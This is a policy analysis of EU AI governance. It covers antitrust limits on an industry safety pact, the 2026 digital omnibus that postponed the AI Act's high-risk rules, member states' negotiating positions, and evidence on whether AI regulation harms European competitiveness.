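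A safety pact between AI companies may break EU competition law even if its motive is good. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce their industry's excess capacity, and held that such an agreement can restrict competition by its object even if it also has a legitimate aim. The closest precedent on technology is the Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety pact would have a much better purpose, but it would also limit technical development.

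A company that breaches Article 101 can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also owe damages to customers. For a large developer, the maximum fine for an unlawful agreement to slow down is more than three times the AI Act's maximum for releasing a poorly tested model. An agreement that breaches Article 101 is also void, so its members could not ask a court to enforce it against a member that broke it. They would have no equivalent of the penalty that made strict oversight the better choice in the two-state example.

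Public statements alone have already led to a lawsuit in the United States, where section 1 of the Sherman Act plays a similar role. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, citing their public statements as evidence of an agreement to slow AI. Companies that separately reach the same decision are not breaking the law, so the plaintiffs will need to show an agreement.

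### Could a safety pact qualify for an exemption?

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, and the companies must prove that theirs meets all of them.

1. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Safer models could count, but Hua and Belfield say companies must show how likely and how large the benefit is. That is hard when the benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen.
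2. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, enough to outweigh higher prices or later products. Much of the benefit of a slowdown would go to people who never buy the models.
3. The restriction must be indispensable. A regulator would ask why each company couldn't just test its own models for longer. The companies could reply that any one of them would lose its customers by waiting alone, which is the argument from the two-state example.
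4. The agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The fourth condition is in tension with the pact's purpose, because a slowdown works best if every leading developer joins, but competition authorities worry least about an agreement that leaves strong rivals outside. The companies could try to satisfy both by limiting only the most dangerous step, such as training models above an agreed size, while continuing to compete on price, features and services.

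The Court has narrowed an older exception to Article 101. In the *Wouters* case of 2002, it accepted a restrictive rule of the Dutch bar because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. Hua and Belfield noted this in 2021 as a possible alternative to the exemption, though the Dutch rule had a public-law character that a private pact would lack. In December 2023 the Court ruled that the exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

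Less ambitious cooperation carries less risk under competition law. Hua and Belfield examined 14 proposals and concluded that they should avoid serious problems if carefully designed. Companies can probably share accident reports or develop common safety tests if they don't discuss prices or release dates.

### Has the Commission given any guidance?

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have issued no guidance on AI safety cooperation. In April it adopted guidelines on Article 101, but these cover technology licensing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on application of Article 101 of the Treaty*. Its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply to AI companies, but Constantin notes that their only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

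The Commission's leaders have also sent mixed signals. The day after von der Leyen's speech on pacing, her competition chief, Teresa Ribera, argued in New York that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In an extract the Commission published, she said a key aim was to stop large technology companies from carrying their past dominance into AI. An AI laboratory's lawyer would probably give more weight to Ribera, because her department investigates cartels.

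Constantin argues that Europe has no waiver to grant, since the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and companies now have to assess their own agreements. This is true of formal exemptions but slightly overstates the problem. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, and in 2020 it sent drug makers a comfort letter so that they could cooperate to prevent shortages during the pandemic. It can also be flexible about benefits that are hard to price. In 2025 it accepted a sustainability agreement among French wine producers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. (Farming has its own, more generous rules, so the comparison is loose.)

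The case for guidance is stronger than the case for a broad exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the laboratories' request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to hold safety talks without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation already fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. These sources all concern US law, but a letter from Brussels listing the topics companies may discuss would meet much the same need.

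### Why a legal duty is different

If the EU required every developer to wait 60 days between training a frontier model and releasing it, the companies would not need to agree on a delay themselves. Article 101 does not apply to conduct that legislation requires, provided the law leaves companies no room to compete on it. The requirement would also bind companies that do not want a pact, such as Meta, and a regulator could punish those that broke it.

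Government encouragement does not give companies the same protection. Companies that agree on a release schedule remain liable even if a minister praised the idea, and a member state that encourages a cartel can itself breach EU law. Von der Leyen's offer to support industry efforts is therefore legally riskier for the companies than the mandatory wait in Amodei's second essay. The Code of Practice avoids most of this risk because each company makes its commitments under the AI Act, not to its rivals.

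### Reasons to refuse even without a race

A government may refuse a common position because it disagrees with others about the danger. Suppose that strict oversight costs each of two states 3 units in delayed products and paperwork, and that investment cannot move between them. If a government thinks that each state that loosens its oversight adds a risk of 2 units to both, it should want a common rule, because if both loosen, each saves 3 and loses 4. A government that puts the added risk at 1 should refuse, because each would save 3 and lose only 2. The second government is refusing in good faith, and a penalty would only force it into a rule it thinks harmful. Supporters of a common position can reply that governments need not agree on the probability of disaster if they agree in advance on a test and on what follows from failing it. A government that thinks the danger remote should expect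 models to pass and the rule to cost it little, but it will have reason to agree only if it trusts the test.

A weak common text may also be worse than none. Leaders who have signed one can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and a binding EU rule can prevent a cautious state from going further on its own. The European Consumer Organisation, for example, said the 2026 deal to revise the AI Act created dangerous loopholes, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. But whether a weak text is worse than none depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Most EU states had no rules of their own for frontier models before the AI Act, so even a modest common duty was an improvement for them. Where a cautious state already has better rules, the common rule should be a minimum that it can exceed.

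The objection about speed is stronger for AI than for most industries. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval, long enough for several generations of models to appear. A government acting alone can usually correct a mistake sooner. The EU can respond by putting only the main duties in the law and leaving details to instruments that it can change quickly, as it did with the Code of Practice and the compute threshold. But officials can also weaken these instruments quickly, and companies will lobby them to do so.

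Finally, states that share a common position try fewer policies. If Britain had adopted the EU's approach in 2023, Europe might not have learned how much a well-staffed institute can discover with developers' consent. And when 27 countries follow the same mistaken rule, they have no neighbour whose results would reveal the mistake. This is a strong argument for letting states supervise AI products differently, as the AI Act does. Researchers will be able to compare Ireland's many supervisors with Cyprus's single commissioner, for example. The argument is weaker for the safety of frontier models, because a country that tries loose rules also puts its neighbours at risk without their agreement.

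## Why did the EU delay parts of the AI Act?

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisors were late, and because many governments wanted lighter rules for industry anyway. The digital omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the rules, also banned some sexual deepfakes and gave the AI Office more power. It left the duties for frontier models almost untouched, although companies had asked to pause those too.

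### What is a high-risk system?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is an AI product whose failures could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. One example is a program that ranks job applicants. Its developer must check the training data for bias against groups such as women or older applicants, keep technical records, and design the program so that a recruiter can overrule it.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring. A second group, under Annex I, covers AI that performs a safety function in products that already had EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

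The Act describes these duties in general terms. For example, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", but a developer needs to know what an inspector will accept as representative. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, and the law presumes that a company following an official standard complies. The European standards bodies were due to deliver the standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline.

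### From proposal to law

In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission said that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities were raising compliance costs. It proposed applying the high-risk rules only after confirming that standards or other compliance support were available. The rules would then apply after six months for listed uses and after 12 months for products. They would apply no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, even if that support was still unavailable.

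Cyprus, which chaired the Council's talks in early 2026, dropped this mechanism and turned the final deadlines into fixed dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that standards were ready, the hiring rules would have started on 1 April 2027 under its proposal. Under the fixed timetable, they start eight months later, however early the standards arrive. This gave companies certainty about the dates, but it also locked in the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

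The Council and the Parliament settled their negotiating positions in March. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because they disagreed about AI in regulated products. They reached a deal on 6 May, and national ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It had passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Many more members were unwilling to endorse the revision, although an election between the two votes makes the comparison inexact. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the revision took effect on 27 July, six days before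 the hiring rules would have started.

### What changed in the timetable?

The final dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus in its adopted form.

| Rule | Old date | Final date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
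| National sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some products the delay is permanent. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches an applicant-ranking program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The omnibus also clarifies that one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and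 model. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off significant redesigns afterwards.

### What did the omnibus loosen and tighten?

Machinery got the largest exemption. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can waive individual AI Act duties where existing product law protects people at least as well. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

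Smaller changes reduce paperwork. Companies with fewer than 750 employees get some of the concessions previously reserved for smaller firms. All employers that use AI must still support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of knowledge. Developers of any AI system, high-risk or not, may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. This loosens privacy rules but could make some systems fairer.

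The new bans go the other way. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system to make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The prohibition also reaches general image generators. If users can easily get such pictures from one and its developer has no reasonable safeguards, the developer may not offer it in the EU. Lawmakers shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content as well, from the six months in earlier drafts to four. (The Council's press release calls it three, but August to December is four.)

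The duties for frontier models in Articles 51 to 55 did not change. The most closely related amendment removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by formal legal act and requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

Germany had asked for the Act's research exemption, which covers AI models as well as finished systems, to include testing in real-world conditions. This change could have mattered more, but lawmakers left the exemption as it was. If they had agreed to it, the Commission would have found it even harder to argue that the Act covered the summer's accidents during testing.

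### What moved to the AI Office?

The omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, belongs to both groups.

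For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy data, order a company to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A national regulator that suspects a breach must ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of AI even when one company makes both the model and the product. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems provided by police forces, border agencies or financial institutions. Governments had fought for most of these exceptions.

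### What did the governments want?

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles written remarks from 21 member states in late February. Governments were still negotiating, and several called their views preliminary, so the remarks are better evidence of what ministries wanted than of how they eventually voted.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
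| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed starting dates | Denmark, Ireland | Accepted |
| A ban on sexual deepfakes | Spain, France, Ireland; Slovenia with a warning about duplication | Accepted |
| No additions that slow the law down | Finland | Rejected |
| Product law takes priority where it overlaps with the AI Act | Germany; Spain if product law is equally detailed | Partly accepted |
| A public register entry for systems that escape the high-risk label | Germany, Ireland, Italy | Kept, with less information |
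| Less paperwork for those same systems | France, Sweden | Mostly rejected |
| A smaller role for the AI Office | Austria, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland | Several exceptions |
| No extra time for marking AI-generated content | Poland | Extra time cut by two months |
| Monitoring guidance by June 2027 instead of December | Denmark, Malta, Slovenia | September 2027 |

Spain called the deepfake ban a red line, citing sexual images that Grok had produced without people's consent. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the law. Finland opposed adding any bans, because companies needed to know their obligations well before August. Spain and the four governments that backed its aim in these comments (France, Ireland, Slovenia and Belgium) had about 30% of the EU's population, too little for a blocking minority. But the deadline helped supporters of a stricter rule,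 because Parliament also wanted a ban and any government that hoped to postpone the high-risk rules needed Parliament's agreement before 2 August.

Governments' objections to the AI Office's powers had little to do with growth. The Netherlands worried that EU officials could inspect Dutch government premises if a ministry or court used AI built on a general-purpose model. Austria argued that police and migration systems need a supervisor independent of politics, and that the Office is not one. Estonia doubted that exclusive EU control was legally justified, especially in cases that did not cross borders. The six governments in that row of the table have about 34% of the EU's population, just short of the share needed to block a law, and France had reserved its position. This probably explains why the six won so many exceptions.

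The governments also restored some protections that the Commission had proposed removing. Under the Commission's proposal, developers would no longer have had to register systems used in sensitive areas if they considered them harmless, such as a program that only reformats CVs. Germany objected that inspectors would no longer know which systems were in use. The registration requirement stayed, but the entry no longer includes the developer's reasons for considering the system harmless, which Italy had called crucial for regulators. Estonia and Slovenia opposed moving responsibility for staff training from companies to governments, and companies kept a weaker version of the duty.

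Governments that simply wanted to loosen the Act as far as possible would have accepted the Commission's text on both points.

Some member states also wanted leniency for themselves. Ireland asked negotiators to consider a German suggestion to give states more time to set up their supervisors, or a pause before the Commission took late states to court.

### The company letters and their critics

The public campaign for a pause began well before the proposal. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. A group of start-up founders and investors made a similar appeal that summer.

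The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Regnier, said there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, but by November the Commission was proposing to delay the high-risk rules. France and Germany had asked for a 12-month delay to those rules that month.

More than 50 civil society organisations and experts answered the companies in July with a letter urging the Commission to defend the Act. In November, 127 organisations warned that the wider digital omnibus, which also covered data protection, could become the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That warning fits the data protection proposals better than the final AI law, which kept most of the high-risk duties, but the critics wrote before negotiators had restored anything. Socialist, liberal and Green members of Parliament also wrote to the Commission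 that autumn to oppose weakening the EU's digital rules.

The critics had a good argument that the delay discouraged companies from preparing early. Those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money on compliance that their slower competitors could now put off. If businesses expect the EU to move a deadline when enough of them are unready, preparing early looks like a mistake.

### Which explanation fits best?

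Late standards are the best-documented reason for the new dates. The European Union's adopted text gives this reason, and other evidence supports it. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline for that guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Only nine member states had named both of their required authorities by mid-June.

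Lawmakers cited the late appointment of national authorities as a reason to give companies more time, but the governments that approved the delay were responsible for those appointments. Companies can also legally comply with the Act without the standards, and the Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are late. The EU could have kept the old date and told regulators to be lenient for a year. Instead, it set a new date that does not depend on when the standards arrive.

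Worry about growth better explains the machinery exemption and the relief for medium-sized companies. Late standards cannot explain either, since neither would become unnecessary once the standards existed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a decisive step "towards a more competitive European Union". The announcement traces the law to Enrico Letta's and Mario Draghi's reports on Europe's economy, and to EU leaders' call in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". The law was part of the seventh of ten simplification packages, and others covered agriculture, chemicals and cars. The EU would probably have tried to simplify the AI Act even if no AI company had asked.

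The influence of lobbying is harder to separate from concern about growth, because companies supplied many of the arguments about growth. Companies asked for a delay in their letters and got part of it in the November proposal, but the Commission had other reasons to act by then. The comments provide more direct evidence of lobbying. Finland cited a proposal from Orgalim, which represents Europe's engineering industries, to move all 12 product laws in one part of Annex I to a lighter regime. The final law moved only machinery. Finland said only that the idea needed discussion, so its comment shows that the industry's request reached the negotiations, but not that it decided the outcome. Germany had separately asked for relief for machinery makers, which fits its longstanding concern for manufacturers.

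American pressure is the least convincing explanation for the law's contents. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that an EU official had described contacts with the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act, so the Commission knew what the administration wanted. But the law kept the duties that fall most heavily on American developers, which are those for frontier models. It also gave the AI Office exclusive control over AI on the largest platforms, most of which are American. American complaints may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, though there is no evidence of this in the official documents in the record.

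### Did the common front break?

The governments revised their position together, and all of them remain bound by the result. Unlike state A in the two-state example, which loosens its rules, no state won a private exemption or began enforcing a weaker version of the Act on its own.

But governments can give in to competitive pressure together. In the version of that example with an outside country, the two European states do better by jointly loosening their rules once the outsider can draw enough investment away from them. The changes for machinery and medium-sized companies look like a mild case of this, because supporters defended them largely as help for European industry. The frontier rules held under the same pressure, probably because few European companies have to follow them. That reason is less reassuring than a shared conviction about safety, and it could weaken if more European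 companies train models above the compute threshold.

The late appointments are closer to a real breach. Most states missed their legal deadline with little immediate consequence, and their lateness then helped justify delaying parts of the Act. A government that dislikes a future AI rule could reasonably conclude that slow preparation works better than open opposition.

Pressure for more changes has already begun. The Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to the lighter regime that now applies to machinery, and Finland supports this. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide which AI Act duties to limit for other products. Lawmakers told it to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays", but they did not say what should happen in December 2027 if these are late again.

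## Do common safety rules make Europe less competitive?

Critics of European AI rules often treat three claims as one: that the rules raise costs, that they delay products, and that they are why Europe has so few frontier developers. The rules do raise costs, although a frontier developer spends very little on complying with the AI Act compared with training a model. Products have also been delayed, but the best-documented delays resulted mostly from privacy and competition law. The evidence for the third claim is weak, and evidence of higher costs or delays does not support it. Europe could, for example, receive every American product six months late and still have strong developers of its own.

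### How far behind is Europe?

| Measure | Europe | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $20.9 billion | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies in 2025 | 639 | 1,953 | 161 |
| Share of world AI computing capacity, latest estimates | About 5% | Nearly 75% | About 11% |

The first three rows come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute. Its figures for Europe include the United Kingdom, which accounts for one of the two models and $5.9 billion of the investment. The research group Epoch AI decides which models are "notable", for example because they advanced the state of the art or are often cited by other researchers. Epoch keeps adding models to its list, so the counts change. The table uses a February 2026 snapshot,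 while Stanford HAI's web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year.

European companies receive about 6% of the world's private investment in AI. Stanford HAI found that this investment grew by 7% in Europe in 2025 and by 160% in the United States, so American companies went from receiving 5.6 times as much as European ones to almost 14 times as much. Europe had one newly funded company for every three in the United States, which suggests that it lacks large funding rounds more than it lacks start-ups. The investment figures cover funding rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, and exclude Chinese state funds.

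Computing capacity is the least certain measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes a European share of roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* cites Epoch AI figures of 5% for the EU and nearly 75% for the United States. China's share is measured by electrical power and would fall to about 5% if measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

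In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) counted chips instead and found the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100s operating in Europe at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. Their count must be partial, since Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, but the ratio of about one to eleven shows a similar gap.

### What did Draghi blame?

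In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economy that the Commission had requested. Supporters of lighter rules cite it more than any other document, but regulation was only one of his explanations for Europe's weak competitiveness.

Draghi also blamed energy prices, finding that companies in the EU paid two to three times the American price for electricity. Another problem was finance, because European companies rely too heavily on banks, which are reluctant to lend to a young company with no profits and little to offer as security. Social Europe's *Why the Draghi Report on EU Markets Matters* notes that he saw the lack of a powerful EU securities regulator as part of that problem. According to Centre for European Reform (2024), he considered it critical to fund high-risk investment through deeper capital markets. Barriers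 between national markets also make it harder for a company that succeeds in one country to expand into the others. On regulation, he criticised overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law.

Draghi estimated that Europe needs an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or about 4–5% of the EU's output, according to HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*. Even the highest estimate below of the AI Act's annual direct costs is less than 1% of that amount.

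Later assessments mostly point to capital and infrastructure. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele call lack of capital the chief cause of Europe's lag in frontier AI. Oxford Economics argues in *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) that planning rules and limited energy capacity are holding back data centres. The Carnegie Endowment partly corrects Draghi in *The Compute Coalition*, estimating that waiting times for power and permits affect a data centre's returns more than the price of electricity does. The Commission's 2026 review of its digital targets identified gaps in semiconductors, computing capacity and specialist skills, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent*. However, most of this work is about infrastructure, so it was unlikely to identify safety rules as the main problem.

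In 2025, Draghi warned that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems must stay proportionate and not hinder innovation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*.

Regulation has probably received more attention than its weight in Draghi's report justifies, because it is the easiest item to change. Chatham House's *Mario Draghi’s competitiveness report sets a political test for the EU* (2024) describes how Germany's finance minister immediately rejected joint borrowing and how small member states have kept blocking a single capital market. The EU can amend a digital law, as it did with the digital omnibus, without new public money or a unanimous vote.

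### What does complying with the AI Act cost?

The effect on frontier developers is easier to assess because they are few and have large budgets. Just before negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft then available, the Parliament's. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second, and spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management (written procedures for checking its own work).

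| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it called its estimate preliminary. The estimate covers only evaluations and paperwork, leaving out the incident reporting and much of the security work that the final Act requires. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be about 4% of the investment in a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

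The burden is heavier for a small company that sells a high-risk product. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 study for the Commission, which estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000–319,000 in the first year on complying with the rules for one such product. The same publication found that the median German AI start-up had raised about €1.4–2.4 million, depending on its risk class. First-year compliance could therefore take 9–22% of what a typical start-up has raised, compared with less than half a percent of the cost of a frontier model.

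Most small companies will never face that bill, because they buy AI rather than develop it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that about 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI and that a tenth of those developers have a high-risk system, which leaves 7,425 companies with such a system.

The 10% share is the assumption most in doubt. In 2021 the Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI study used five language models and human reviewers to classify the products of 628 German AI start-ups, and found that 25.4% of the start-ups it could classify had at least one high-risk product. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Commission counted applications while the study counted start-ups, including those with only one high-risk product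 among several. Even so, the Commission's range looks low for start-ups. The study also found no sign that high-risk start-ups were receiving less investment, but its funding data dates from July 2024, before the Act was in force.

#### Why do the totals differ so much?

The most widely quoted figure is also the least reliable. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, or about €6 billion a year, and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The Commission estimated that it would cost providers of high-risk systems at most €600 million a year, including verification. Both estimates drew on research led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, which published a reply to Mueller's paper (CEPS, 2021).

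The gap depends partly on the cost of quality management. Mueller counted the full cost of setting up a quality management system, whereas Commission officials said that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk. If compliance adds 17% to the cost of a high-risk system, and all systems otherwise cost the same, the average increase is 17% when every system is high-risk but 1.7% when one in ten is.

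Industry estimates are higher than the Commission's. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article also cites the German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year for one company's certification and staff.

The Commission's newer estimates are not much more reliable. In November 2025, its staff estimated that the proposed omnibus would save €297–433 million a year. More than half of that came from one assumption, that training staff in AI costs each of the 222,750 companies up to €1,000 more because of the Act. Another €68–204 million came from a survey in which companies guessed how much more they would pay without technical standards. The survey's published percentages are consistent with a sample of 43 companies, nearly half of them with more than 750 employees. For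 the proposal's other measures, the staff admitted they had no reliable evidence of costs.

### What happened under the EU's data protection law?

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the closest large precedent, and economists have studied it in detail.

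In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology companies before and after the law took effect. They found that the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the United States and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%. This comparison removes trends that affected both places equally. But it covers only the first few months, when uncertainty was highest, and it overstates the damage if some investors moved their money from Europe to America.

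Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Some apps would have disappeared anyway, and because the store is worldwide, there is no clean comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. The fall in new apps is the more worrying result because, Janßen and colleagues argue, nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

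In a third study, Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. They found that after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. They calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This study is the most relevant to AI, which depends on both data and computing, and it followed companies for longer than the venture study did.

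The studies make a good case that a broad EU law can reduce investment and new products. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The GDPR applied to nearly every business that handled personal data, and even to hobbyists with a free app, for whom a few hundred euros of legal work was reason enough to quit. A company that can afford to train a model above the Act's threshold will not quit over €1 million. The Act's rules for high-risk products are more like the GDPR because they also impose fixed costs on many small companies, so it is reasonable to worry that they could cause a similar loss of new products.

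The studies also measure losses without measuring what people gained in privacy. Removing an app that secretly sells its users' locations is part of a privacy law's purpose, but in these data it looks the same as removing a good product.

### Why did AI products reach Europe late?

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy questions from the Irish regulator |
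| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None given; Britain waited too |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition rules, according to Apple |

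The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after four of these five products had reached the EU. Companies might have held products back because they expected the Act, but the regulators and companies involved mostly cited other laws as the reason. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 was also a privacy case. The Sora delay is also hard to blame on the AI Act because the Act does not apply to products offered only in Britain.

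Apple's AI features are an unusually clear case of a company delaying a release in the EU over competition law. Apple offered the features on Macs there months before it offered them on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. The AI Act and the GDPR do not distinguish between the two devices, so neither can explain the difference. The delay was still Apple's decision. The Commission denied that its rules required Apple to wait, and a company in a dispute with a regulator has some reason to make the rules look burdensome.

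Delay can cost a company much more than compliance. A developer with €20 billion in turnover, a quarter of it from the EU, would lose about €83 million in sales (€20 billion × 0.25 × 0.10 × 2/12) if a model that would raise its European sales by 10% were delayed by two months. That is roughly 80 times what The Future Society estimated for the paperwork on a large model. European customers would also lose the use of the model during the delay. Even a rule that is cheap to comply with could therefore do real harm if it held up launches. The Code of Practice limits this risk because it imposes no waiting period.

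### Do rules explain the missing frontier developers?

The first difficulty with the claim that common safety rules make Europe less competitive is that Europe was losing ground before the rules applied. Google bought DeepMind, the most successful AI laboratory to start in Europe, in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied and a decade before the AI Act became law. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the leading American laboratories already had far more money and computing power than any European rival.

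American companies that sell in the EU must also follow the AI Act, so the Act gives them no advantage over European companies there. They can, however, first earn money in a larger home market.

Comparisons between countries do not fit the claim well either. Dividing Stanford HAI's 2025 AI investment figures by population gives about $840 per person in the United States and $85 in Britain, where the AI Act is not in force. Sweden and Belgium, which are under the Act, received about $90 and $100, although a single large deal can shift the figures for countries of that size. Japan, whose 2025 AI law contains no fines, received $9. China requires developers to register public chatbots and assess their security before launch, but its developers still released 30 notable models, helped by a home market largely closed to American rivals.

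Regulation may still have had an effect. Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, and its companies usually want European customers, so it is a poor example of a country without European rules. From 2021 onwards, investors may have expected strict AI rules and put their money elsewhere. The effect could also come from many laws combined, including employment and tax law, none of which would look decisive alone. But Britain is not doing much better than its neighbours, as it should be if the AI Act were the main obstacle.

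### Could one rulebook help European companies?

Supporters argue that common rules save companies money, because a company that complies with one law can sell in 27 countries. Separate national laws may be worse than no regulation at all. If the EU had not acted, Italy and Spain might have written different laws for the same hiring software, and a start-up in Tallinn selling in both would have had to pay lawyers in each.

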